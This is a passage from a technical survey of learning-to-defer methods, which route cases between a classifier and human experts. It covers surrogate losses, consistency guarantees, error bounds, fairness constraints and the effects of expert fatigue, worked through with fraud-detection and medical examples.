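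Under several assumptions, including that scores are linear in the input, the total excess cost over T rounds compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. Halving the bound on the average excess cost per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds. It takes only four times as many if one option is almost always clearly the best, but the paper does not claim that its test data meet this condition.

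One test used 100,000 news stories in four categories. Three artificial experts each knew two categories and guessed on the rest, and over time each expert's knowledge shifted to the two categories it had been guessing on. The system kept sending stories mostly to experts who were right about them, and its overall accuracy rose as the experts changed. However, nothing limits the workload, so an available expert can get every story.

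An expert's accuracy can also change with workload. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), human accuracy depends on how much work the person has already done, and the deferral policy considers that workload along with the image. Deferring a case can then lead to mistakes on later ones. If a case raises an analyst's error rate by 0.1 percentage points for the next 50 cases, deferring it adds 0.05 expected mistakes on top of the analyst's chance of getting that case wrong.

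### Experts with different biases

Choosing one expert per case also means inheriting that expert's biases. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) instead give the classifier and every expert a weight for each input and take a weighted vote. Another version consults fewer experts by drawing a small committee at random, with experts who have larger weights more likely to be chosen. To keep a few good experts from getting all the work, training randomly ignores each expert's answer some of the time.

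Two variants aim at fairness between groups. The balanced variant gives each group equal weight in training, regardless of size. The minimax variant minimises the highest loss of any group.

The first large test used about 25,000 Twitter posts, which the system had to label as offensive or not. A language model had marked about 36 per cent of them as African-American English. Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 experts, 15 of whom were less accurate on the posts marked as African-American English than on the others. Accuracy is in per cent.

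| Method | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89 | 96 | 86 |
| Random committee | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| Weighted vote | 92 | 97 | 89 |
| Weighted vote, balanced | 94 | 98 | 92 |
| Weighted vote, minimax | 98 | 97 | 98 |

The simulated experts made their mistakes independently, which makes any kind of vote look more accurate than it would be with real people, who tend to get the same posts wrong. If nineteen people are each right 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99 per cent of the time.

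Keswani and colleagues then collected labels for 1,471 posts from 170 online workers, whose accuracy ranged from 38 to 98 per cent. Of these workers, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on the other posts, by 8.5 points. A system that chooses experts by input should be able to benefit from these opposite biases.

The weighted vote raised accuracy from the classifier's 78 per cent to 85. Accuracy rose by only 3 points on posts in African-American English, compared with 11 on the other posts, and the fair variants made no significant difference. A plain majority of the roughly ten people who had labelled each post was right about 87 per cent of the time, so the learned weights did no better than counting votes. The cheaper version needed committees of about 60 to match or beat the classifier.

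The likely reason is too little data about each worker. Most workers had labelled 50 to 100 posts, compared with 2,900 decisions per analyst in the fraud tests. For a worker who is right on 80 per cent of 25 posts in one dialect, the standard error of that accuracy is 8 points, about as large as the typical bias.

Limits on people's time could bring a disparity back even if the bank or website knew everyone's biases exactly. Suppose only two moderators read a certain dialect well. The price rule gives them the posts on which their advantage over their colleagues is largest, and the rest go to people who misread the dialect more often. This minimises the total number of mistakes, but a disproportionate share of those mistakes affects speakers of that dialect.

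## Learning a deferral rule from data

The optimal rules for one expert and for several depend on comparing expected losses that nobody knows exactly. A bank can estimate these losses from past cases and compare the estimates. It can also train a single network to decide who answers, aiming to lower the system risk directly, but the system risk is a poor training loss.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Suppose the classifier gets a payment wrong and the analyst gets it right. The loss is 1 as long as the system keeps the payment, and drops to 0 once the score for deferring exceeds the other scores. Nearly every tiny change in the parameters leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag add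 that minimising the system risk by other means is computationally hard. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same rule.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. A network for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, which it turns into positive shares q that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. For a training example with true label y,

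loss = −ln q_y − [expert right] · ln q_defer

The bracket is 1 if the expert got this example right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a payment is fraudulent and the network currently gives "honest" a share of 0.5, "fraudulent" 0.2 and "defer" 0.3. The loss is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81 if the analyst was right and 1.61 if not. The table shows how far one step of gradient descent moves each score, in multiples of the step size.

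| | Honest | Fraudulent | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Analyst wrong | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Over many similar payments these pushes balance out. If a is the probability that the expert is right about x, the loss is lowest when each label y gets a share of p(y|x) / (1 + a) and deferral gets a / (1 + a). For payments with a 60 per cent chance of fraud and analysts who are right 85 per cent of the time, the shares are 0.32 for "fraudulent", 0.22 for "honest" and 0.46 for "defer". Deferral gets the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label, which is the difference rule without a fee.

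Verma and others extended this to several experts in 2023 by giving each expert an output and a term of its own, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, recount:

loss = −ln q_y − sum over experts j of [expert j right] · ln q_j

Suppose three analysts looked at the same fraudulent payment and the first two were right. If the shares are 0.4 for "honest", 0.15 for "fraudulent" and 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 for the analysts, the loss is 1.90 + 1.61 + 1.90 = 5.40. A training step raises the scores of "fraudulent" and the first two analysts, and lowers the scores of "honest" and the third analyst.

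Mao and colleagues allow general costs between 0 and 1 by replacing the bracket with 1 − c_j(x, y). The costs can depend on the label here too, because training examples include y.

### What consistency promises

A surrogate loss is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimizing it also minimizes the system risk. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent. Consistency assumes that the model can represent any function, which real models cannot do, so theorists have defined two stronger or more practical properties.

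- Realizable consistency concerns the case in which some model of the type being trained would make the whole system free of errors. Minimising the surrogate over models of that type must then produce an error-free system.
- A consistency bound applies to a given class of models. It limits how far the system risk can be above its minimum when the surrogate is a certain amount above its own.

A bound implies basic consistency, but in deferral it does not imply realizable consistency, because it contains correction terms that can stay above zero even when an error-free system exists.

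By 2023, researchers had a loss with realizable consistency for one expert, but they did not know whether it was also consistent in the basic sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it was, and found losses with all three properties for any cost c(x, y). They then studied several experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). The table shows what was already known and what that paper added. "Joint" means that the classifier and the deferral rule are learned together, and "two-stage" means that the classifier is already fixed.

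| Losses for several experts | Consistent | Realizable consistency | Consistency bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, before 2025 | yes | no | yes |
| Two-stage, before 2025 | yes | only for constant costs | yes |
| Joint, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-stage, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |

The result in the last row holds for two experts, one of which is the fixed classifier, and for more than two under additional assumptions. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, the 2025 analysis is the most general of its kind.

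These properties have been a poor guide to how well a loss trains. The 2025 joint loss with all three is one minus the total share of the correct label and the correct experts. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out that its gradient almost vanishes when that total is small, which is when the network most needs correcting. In their test on forest-cover data, the model trained with this loss deferred every input. An older loss has realizable consistency but not the basic kind, and when Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, the model never deferred. The classifier's training loss fell to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring had no benefit on the training data.

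### Training the classifier with the rule or before it

Two-stage training is simpler, but a classifier trained to answer everything may not be the best one for the inputs it ends up keeping.

Okati and colleagues give a condition under which the best classifier for full automation is not the best one for deferral. If the average gradient of its loss over the inputs that the optimal rule would defer is not zero, some other classifier gives a lower system risk. At the optimum for full automation, the gradients over all inputs cancel out, so in this case the gradients over the kept inputs do not cancel out on their own. Once the deferred inputs no longer count, adjusting the classifier's parameters can reduce its loss on the kept inputs.

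Suppose a model can only predict the same number for every case, and the true value is 0 for half the cases and 1 for the rest. Its best prediction is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25. If an expert handles all the cases with value 1 perfectly, the system's loss falls to 0.125, and retraining the model to predict 0 reduces it to zero. A model flexible enough to give the best answer to every input does not have to compromise between cases, so its gradients are zero everywhere and specialising does not improve it. Joint training therefore helps most when models or data are limited.

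Okati and colleagues alternate between finding which training examples the expert should take and retraining the classifier on the others. At the end, they train a second model to predict whether the expert or the classifier should answer, since new inputs come without labels. In a small regression test, the data followed two different curves and the model could fit only one.

| Classifier | Deferral rule | Average loss |
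|---|---|---|
| Trained for full automation | none | 0.0053 |
| Trained for full automation | best for this classifier | 0.0020 |
| Trained for deferral | best for this classifier | 0.0009 |
| Trained for deferral | best for the other classifier | 0.0031 |

On tweets and galaxy images, their method also had a lower error than four alternatives, including Mozannar and Sontag's. Its best results came with deferral limits of 80 and 60 per cent. Both data sets used the most common human answer as the true label, which favours deferring to people.

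Alves and colleagues trained their classifier on all cases because, they argue, a specialised one is fragile when experts are absent. The last row of the table supports this. If the expert is absent, the model that predicts 0 everywhere has a loss of 0.5, twice that of the model it replaced. Alves and colleagues also note that, with several experts, an earlier method that trained the classifier separately outperformed a joint method.

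Mozannar and Sontag's experiments gave mixed results for joint training. They compared it with what they call the confidence baseline, which trains one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right, then defers when the expert looks more reliable than the classifier. They describe this baseline as consistent too, so consistency is no reason to prefer either method. In their simplest test, the data came from two groups, the expert was very good on one of them, and the models could only draw straight boundaries. The ideal classifier in this test ignores the group on which the expert is very good.

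Joint training beat the baseline there by an average of 6.4 points of accuracy, but only with a modified loss that drops the label term whenever the expert is right. With the original loss, it matched the baseline. The modified loss is not consistent. Suppose a label has a probability of 90 per cent and an expert is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the label. The label term then counts only when the expert is wrong, so the label gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and deferral gets 0.6. The system therefore defers, even though the expert is less likely to be right than the classifier.

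On real images from CIFAR-10, the original loss beat the baseline by about one point on average, and with only 2,000 training images it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy against the baseline's 62.3. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two. On tweets, the two methods performed about equally.

### Why fees and extra experts can weaken the classifier

Even with one expert, a deferral fee can make a classifier underfit, that is, fail to learn patterns that its training data would support. Suppose the cost c of deferring is 0.05, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. When the expert is wrong, c is 1.05 and the weight 1 − c is negative, so the network could lower its loss without limit by pushing the share of deferral towards zero. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula keeps the weights from going negative by setting each option's weight to the highest cost on that example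 minus the option's own cost.

When the expert is wrong, the true label now has a weight of 1.05, deferral has 0, and each wrong label has 0.05. With 100 labels, the 99 wrong ones add up to 4.95, so the true label has only 17.5 per cent of the total weight. Giving wrong labels some weight is called label smoothing, which developers sometimes use on purpose in small amounts, but here the fee causes it unintentionally. Narasimhan and others identified the problem in 2022, according to Liu and colleagues, and proposed correcting the deferral rule after training.

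Liu and colleagues found that several experts cause a similar problem without any fee. Each expert adds a term to the loss, so the share of a label at the optimum is

p(y|x) / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies on x)

With three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time, a label with a probability of 90 per cent gets a share of 0.9 / 3.4, or 26 per cent.

| Experts, each 80% accurate | Share of the 90% label | Share of each expert | Lead of the label |
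|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 26.5% | 23.5% | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 0.6 points |

The label stays ahead in every row, which is why the loss is consistent. But the network has to learn an ever smaller difference from a finite number of examples.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a small image network and up to 20 artificial experts on dog breeds. Each expert was right on 85 per cent of images of its own five breeds and 75 per cent of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding experts could therefore not make an ideal system worse. The table gives the system's percentage error for two standard losses, with and without Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy. The one-versus-all loss gives every label and every expert a separate yes-or-no output.

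| Experts | Shared outputs, standard | Shared outputs, with remedy | One-versus-all, standard | One-versus-all, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| 12 | 46.36 | 41.50 | 57.66 | 42.45 |
| 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |

The one-versus-all loss deteriorated most, even though, as Montreuil and colleagues note, its best outputs are the true probabilities for any number of experts. Flattening therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the expert outputs take up too much of the network they share with the classifier.

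### Two competing repairs

The remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training example, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The denominator in the formula for the label's share becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it cannot exceed 2. In the example with three experts, if their mistakes are independent, the 90 per cent label has a share of 45 per cent instead of 26.

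On ImageNet, the remedy worked about as well as it could. Going from 4 to 20 experts improves expert accuracy by 10 points on 80 of 1,000 categories, so an ideal system would gain at most 0.8 points. PiCCE with shared outputs gained 0.78. The remedy worked only partly on Chaoyang, a set of images labelled by real experts. As the team grew from two to eight, the error still rose from 1.22 to 2.04 per cent with shared outputs, compared with a rise from 1.32 to 3.35 per cent with the standard loss.

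Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best expert is also the one who would most raise the chance that someone in a group is right, whichever group they join. This condition can fail. Suppose that, on payments that look alike, one analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and two specialists are each right half the time. On each payment, exactly one of the specialists is right, but nothing in the payment shows which. PiCCE's loss is lowest when the two specialists share all the reward, so if no label is more than 50 per cent likely, the system defers to one of them instead of the more accurate analyst.

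Montreuil and colleagues raise a different objection, about what happens during training. In the earlier example, two of the three analysts were right, with shares of 0.2 and 0.15. PiCCE raises the first analyst's score but lowers the second's. A small initial lead can therefore grow until the system stops using the other expert. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on inputs where the other experts were also right.

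Their alternative gives up the shared outputs. One part of the network estimates the label probabilities p, which add up to 1, and a separate output u_j estimates the probability that expert j is right:

loss = −ln p_y − (λ / J) · sum over experts j of ln(probability given to what expert j did)

That probability is u_j if the expert was right and 1 − u_j if not. J is the number of experts, and λ sets how much they count in training. The system defers if the largest u_j exceeds the largest p. Adding an expert does not change any other target, so the targets do not flatten.

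The design also has a consistency bound. If λ/J is at least 1/4, the system's excess error is at most 2.83 times the square root of the surrogate's excess. An older bound for the shared outputs has the factor √(2(J + 1)), which is also 2.83 for three experts and grows as experts are added. Neither bound is much use as a practical guarantee, because the surrogate would have to be within about 0.00001 of its minimum to ensure that the system is within one percentage point of the best possible error.

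On CIFAR-10 with 32 largely redundant artificial experts, the separate outputs reached a system accuracy of 91.9 per cent, compared with 90.8 for a classifier with no experts and 85.9 for PiCCE. On forest-cover data with five models as experts, system accuracy was 93.4 per cent, but the system's own classifier scored 94.1. If both figures cover the same test inputs, the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

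This new design is close to the confidence baseline that Mozannar and Sontag tried to beat in 2020. It trains an ordinary classifier, estimates how reliable each expert is, and compares that with the classifier's confidence, although the estimates may share a network. It loses most of the specialisation that joint training offers, but the classifier remains usable when an expert is unavailable. It is also the easiest design to build from a selective classifier, which already supplies the label probabilities and lacks only the estimates of expert reliability.

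### Paying for expert decisions

Most of these losses require every expert's decision on every training example, which is expensive for a large team. Mozannar and Sontag tried filling in missing decisions. They had human labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict which of the other images a typical person would get wrong, then trained the deferral system on both sets. The system classified 96.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 95.1 per cent for the confidence baseline and 95.2 per cent for the simulated person alone.

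DeSalvo and colleagues instead choose which decisions to buy. Their main algorithm works with a fixed classifier and keeps a set of candidate deferral rules that the data have not yet ruled out. For each labelled example it does the following:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Measure how much the surviving rules disagree about the part of the loss that involves this expert.
3. Buy the expert's decision with a probability equal to the largest disagreement.
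4. If it bought the decision, weight it by one over its chance of being bought (inverse-probability weighting again).
5. Discard rules whose estimated loss is clearly above the lowest.

When some candidate rule fits perfectly, the expected number of purchases grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples rather than linearly. The proof assumes that at least one expert is right on every input.

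In tests on ten data sets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of a method that bought every decision. It bought about 35 to 40 per cent of the decisions with two experts, and below 30 per cent with more. Much of this saving comes from buying at most one decision per example, which alone limits purchases to 50 per cent with two experts and to under 4 per cent with 26, as in the letter-recognition data set. With two experts, the measure of disagreement cut purchases by a further fifth to a third.

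The test conditions also favoured the algorithm. Each artificial expert was perfect on one class and guessed on the others, so at least one expert was always right. The algorithm chose among a few thousand simple rules prepared in advance, which is far easier than training a large network on purchased decisions.

### The regression experiment behind the claim

Mao and colleagues set selective classification aside in their 2024 regression paper, citing an experiment from Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023). The task in the 2023 paper, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, is to predict a number or reject the input at a known cost c. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of y given x, and the best rule rejects x if the variance of y given x exceeds c.

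Cheng and colleagues train the predictor h and the rejection rule together by minimising

(h(x) − y)² · A(x) + c · B(x)

where A(x) is a smooth penalty that grows as the rule leans towards accepting x, and B(x) one that grows as it leans towards rejecting. They report that this method beat almost all of the selective methods they tried, including SelectiveNet, when every method rejected the same share of inputs.

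The result concerns plain abstention, so it has little bearing on deferral. Both approaches have the same optimal rule. Cheng and colleagues present their rule as a generalisation of an earlier result from selective regression, and under squared loss the variance is the conditional risk r(x) of the optimal predictor. Any difference in performance must therefore come from how well each method learned the rule. Selective methods face a harder problem in regression than in classification in one respect, because the predicted value gives no first estimate of the risk, unlike a classifier's probabilities.

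Part of their theory matters for deferral. If A(x) is always above zero, the predictor still learns the right answer for inputs the system rejects. If A(x) can reach zero, the guarantee covers only the inputs the system should accept. A designer who worries about experts being unavailable can therefore keep A(x) above zero, so that the predictor stays useful on all inputs even when it is trained together with the rule.

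Learning the predictor and the rejection rule together may not be what makes a method good at this task. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) trained an ordinary regression network first and then fitted several rejection rules to the features in its second-to-last layer, one of them with SelectiveNet's selection head. The paper concludes from these tests that SelectiveNet's good results in earlier work came from its architecture and its use of those features, not from joint training.

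## What can be guaranteed for a system that defers

However a bank trains its deferral rule, it will want an upper limit on how often the finished system errs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold certificate carries over directly because it requires no assumptions about the score that ranks the inputs. The bound stays valid if the bank ranks by estimated deferral advantage instead of confidence, provided it fits that estimate on data separate from the calibration cases. A score fitted to the calibration cases could make the accepted ones look safer than they are.

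The bound still covers only accepted inputs. In the four-group example, deferring group D leaves a selective risk of 14 per cent at 75 per cent coverage, so the classifier's mistakes make up 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 per cent of all inputs. With only these two figures, the expert could be wrong on every deferred input, so the limit on system error is 10.5 + 25 = 35.5 per cent. Knowing that expert 1 errs on 15.75 per cent of inputs overall lowers the limit to 10.5 + 15.75 = 26.25 per cent, which is still above the true system error of 21.75 per cent because the limit has to allow for all of the expert's mistakes falling in group D.

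Comparing systems by such a limit can also lead to choosing the worse one. Deferring C is the better choice, but it raises the limit from 35.5 to 38 per cent.

### Testing the whole system at once

A direct test needs calibration cases with true labels and, wherever the rule defers, the expert's decision. Suppose the bank has 2,000 such cases and fixed its rule beforehand. Each case yields a 1 if the system's answer was wrong and a 0 if it was right, whoever gave it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true system error exceeds the observed rate by no more than

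√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 2.7 percentage points. If the system got 435 cases wrong (21.75 per cent), the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 24.5 per cent. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that inequalities of this kind are looser than the exact binomial calculation, which gives a bound of 23.3 per cent here. But Hoeffding's inequality also works when fees make the losses take values other than 0 or 1, and the margin grows in proportion to the range of the losses.

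The bank could instead bound the 1,500 accepted and 500 deferred cases separately. For both bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each needs 97.5 per cent confidence, which gives margins of 3.5 and 6.1 points. Weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, the margins add up to 4.1 points, and even that assumes the 75 per cent coverage is known exactly.

Most of the difference arises because adding the margins allows for bad luck with the analysts and the classifier at once, although in a single sample bad luck with one often coincides with good luck with the other. At 95 per cent confidence each, the weighted margins are 2.37 and 1.37 points, which add up to 3.7. Because the errors are independent, their combined margin is √(2.37² + 1.37²) = 2.74 points, which is the margin of the direct test. The remaining 0.4 points of the difference come from dividing the 5 per cent failure probability between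 two bounds. Separate bounds are still useful to a bank that expects to replace its analysts, because the classifier's bound stays valid.

Choosing the rule on the same data widens the margin surprisingly little. If the bank tries 100 thresholds on the 2,000 cases and keeps the best, dividing δ by 100 brings it to 4.4 points.

Bounds on a training procedure are much looser. The theorem of DeSalvo and colleagues limits how far a learned rule's expected loss can exceed that of the best candidate. With two experts, 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 training examples, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is 1.02, which is uninformative if losses run from 0 to 1. With a million examples, it falls to 0.11. A bank that wants a usable number should therefore set cases aside for testing.

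### Deferral under limits

The bank may also have to limit, for example, its analysts' workload or the share of frauds it misses. Mohammad-Amin Charusaie and Samira Samadi solve this problem in general form in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Their set-up has four steps.

1. Treat deferral as one more option beside the K labels. A rule gives each input x a list of K + 1 probabilities f_j(x), one per option, that add up to 1.
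2. List each option's chance of being right, ψ₀(x). For a label this is its posterior probability, and for deferral it is the probability that the expert is right about x.
3. For each limit i, list how much of it each option uses up, ψ_i(x).
4. Maximise E[ sum over j of f_j(x) · ψ₀,j(x) ] subject to E[ sum over j of f_j(x) · ψ_i,j(x) ] ≤ δ_i for every limit.

The objective and the limits are all linear in f, so this is a linear programme, but it has a separate set of variables for every possible input. The table gives the entries for three common limits.

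| Limit on | Used by answering with a label | Used by deferring |
|---|---|---|
| deferral rate | 0 | 1 |
| error rate within class k | chance that the true label is k, divided by the share of class k (0 if the answer is k) | chance that the true label is k and the expert errs, divided by the share of class k |
| gap between two groups in their rate of positive answers | s if the answer is positive, otherwise 0 | s × chance that the expert's answer is positive |

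Here s is one over the group's share of the population, with a minus sign for one of the two groups. Each limit can be used because it depends only on the system's final answer and on who gives it, which rules out a limit on what the classifier would have predicted for deferred inputs.

The solution generalises the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result about testing one hypothesis against another. The lemma identifies the test that detects a real effect most often for a given rate of false alarms. It ranks observations by how much more probable they are under one hypothesis than under the other, and raises the alarm above a cut-off. In effect, it spends a budget of false alarms where each one buys the most detection. Charusaie and Samadi prove that with more options and limits, the best rule picks the option with the highest

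ψ₀,j(x) − sum over i of k_i · ψ_i,j(x)

and randomises where options tie. Each k_i is the same for all inputs and acts as the price of limit i. If a price comes out negative, the rule would do better not to use up that limit. When the only limit is on the deferral rate, the rule defers wherever the expert's chance of being right exceeds that of the best label by more than k, which is the threshold on the deferral advantage again.

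A limit on missed frauds has the same effect as a label-dependent cost. The earlier analysts miss 5 per cent of frauds and block 30 per cent of honest payments. If their fee is ignored and there is no limit, the system should defer payments whose probability of fraud is between 0.24 and 0.93. If meeting the limit requires counting every missed fraud double, that range shifts to between 0.14 and 0.88.

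This answers the claim that a fixed selection rate cannot accommodate deferral. A constrained formulation can treat the rate as one linear limit among others and include label-dependent costs through their averages at x. The lemma allows any number of options, so adding experts only makes the lists longer. However, the formulation needs estimates of the experts' behaviour, not just the classifier's confidence.

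Under fairness limits, the classifier and the deferral rule may need to be chosen together. Suppose the classifier and the expert each give positive answers to half of both groups, independently of each other. In one group the system keeps the classifier's positive answers and defers the rest, and in the other it does the reverse. The system then gives positive answers to 75 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second, although the classifier and the expert each treat the groups alike. The optimal rule corrects for this by shifting the scores. With equally large groups and a fairness penalty of 0.05, the classifier's cut-off for a positive answer is 0.55 in one group and 0.45 in the other. The score for deferring shifts by 0.1 times the expert's chance of answering positively, which varies from input to input, so one adjustment per group is not enough.

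### Why the rule has to randomise

Charusaie and Samadi also prove that finding the best deterministic rule under a deferral budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It is hard for the same reason as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the objects are types of input, each type's weight is its share of all inputs, and its value is the number of mistakes that deferring it avoids.

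Suppose the system may defer half of its inputs. One type makes up 30 per cent of all inputs and has a deferral advantage of 40 points. Two others make up 25 per cent each, with advantages of 35 points. Deferring the first type lowers the system error by 12 points but leaves no room to defer all of another. Deferring the other two lowers it by 17.5 points. A randomised rule can defer all of the first type and four fifths of one of the others, which lowers the error by 19 points.

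As with a coverage floor, this matters little unless large groups of inputs tie. With 10,000 equally common inputs that all score differently, ranking by advantage and stopping at the budget lowers accuracy by at most one input, or 0.01 percentage points. Charusaie and Samadi also give a fast method for the budget problem that comes this close on a finite sample.

### From the theorem to a working rule

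In practice, the method first trains models to estimate the probabilities in the lists. With a single limit, it then searches a validation set for the smallest penalty that keeps the system within the limit. This search is easy because raising the penalty never increases the quantity being limited. With several limits, the method has to try combinations of penalties.

The estimated rule exceeds its limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of validation cases, plus an amount for errors in the estimated probabilities. Quadrupling n roughly halves the first amount. A second theorem gives a similar rate for the accuracy lost, provided that small changes in the penalty attached to the limit noticeably change how much of the limit the rule uses. Both theorems apply only when there is a single limit. The bound on accuracy is also very sensitive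 to poor estimates: if the estimates are off by one percentage point and the theorem's constants equal 1, one term alone allows a loss of 80 points. The bank would again learn more from testing the finished system than from these bounds.

Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on COMPAS, where the task is to predict which of 7,214 criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. People had assessed 1,000 of the cases. The test limited the gap in positive predictions between white and non-white defendants. Averaged over ten runs, the method reached smaller gaps than two earlier approaches, but it was not necessarily more accurate where the gap did not matter. They also tested it on ACSIncome, which has 1.6 million census records, with a simulated expert who was 85 per cent accurate for white people and 60 per cent accurate for others. The method kept the difference in error rates between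 racial groups within the chosen limits on test data, and accuracy rose as the limits loosened.

### What deferring changed

A bound on system error does not show whether deferral helped. For that, the bank has to compare the analysts' answers with the ones the classifier would have given on the same payments. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a question about cause and effect, like asking what a drug did for the patients who took it. Their main quantity is the effect on the deferred:

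τ = (expert's accuracy on deferred inputs) − (classifier's accuracy on the same inputs)

In the earlier example, the classifier would have got 120 of the bank's 1,000 alerts wrong. The effect τ is +7 points if the analysts get 50 wrong and −3 points if they get 150 wrong. Palomba and colleagues stress that τ differs from the usual comparison of system accuracy with classifier accuracy. But the difference between those two accuracies is τ times the deferral rate, so anyone who knows the rate can convert one into the other.

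The paper estimates τ for seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real data sets, and discusses the most accurate method on each. On hate speech, the effect was about 2 points when people answered everything and 30 points when they answered only the tenth that the rule selected. On galaxy images, deferral brought no demonstrable benefit. The effect was negative whenever people answered more than 30 per cent of the inputs, and not significantly different from zero at lower deferral rates. On chest X-rays, the effect reached 26 points for male patients but was smaller and not significant for female patients. The paper concludes that deferral benefits men but not women, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. A direct test of the difference would be more convincing.

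Sometimes either the classifier's or the human's answer is missing. A hospital that introduces a classifier has no doctor's diagnosis for the patients the classifier handles, and an outside auditor may not get the classifier's predictions for deferred patients. In these situations, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. If both decision-makers' accuracy changes smoothly with the score used for deferral, any jump in accuracy at the threshold is the effect of switching from one decision-maker to the other.

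This estimate applies only at the threshold, but that is where a bank would decide whether to defer slightly more cases. If experts are free and unlimited, the jump should be zero at the best threshold. If their workload is limited and inputs are ranked by the true advantage of deferring them, the jump should equal the gain from slightly more expert time. On the synthetic data, the jump was −36 points at 20 per cent coverage and +49 at 60 per cent. It was close to zero between 40 and 50 per cent, where the system was most accurate. Most estimates on real data were not significant, partly because few test cases lie near any one threshold.

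### When experts react to the system

Both the causal estimates and Hoeffding's inequality assume that cases do not affect each other. This assumption fails when an analyst gets tired, because earlier cases then affect how well the analyst judges later ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If a system defers a quarter of its cases and nearly all of them are healthy, a drop of this size raises the system error by about 2.8 points, which is as much as the entire margin from 2,000 calibration cases.

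Mou and colleagues apply the difference rule using the expert's current chance of being right, which they estimate from recent results with a recurrent network, a model that carries information from one case to the next. Their method did better than ordinary deferral methods in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. In use, however, the network receives results only for deferred cases. If the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* does not rely on such evidence because it assumes a particular curve for how accuracy falls with workload, but this helps only if the curve is right.

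A cautious bank could treat each working shift, rather than each payment, as one independent observation. If its 2,000 calibration cases came from 20 equally long shifts, Hoeffding's margin would grow from 2.7 points to 27. A bound that accounted for how much the shifts actually differed could be much tighter, but the bank would still need data from many days.

Experts may also behave differently because they know about the system. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a system that buys experts' numerical predictions and learns to correct their habitual errors. Its total excess cost over T rounds grows only slightly faster than √T. They assume, among other things, that asking an expert changes neither the answer nor the outcome. This is reasonable for a weather model, since a forecast does not affect the weather, but doubtful for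 a doctor.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians missed more conditions after a model withheld its prediction. The study had 259 participants who treated patients with acute breathing failure. Each handled three cases without AI and then six with it. On the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, treatment accuracy was 62 per cent without AI and 50 per cent when the model's predictions were shown. The clinicians whose model withheld predictions had confirmed beforehand that they should make their own assessment when it did so. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness may have contributed to the errors made with it.

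The message people see when a system defers can also improve their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, people became significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. A calibration sample should therefore come from experts who see the same messages and have the same workload as they will in use, because decisions from before the system existed may overstate or understate their accuracy with it.

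### Evidence from clinics

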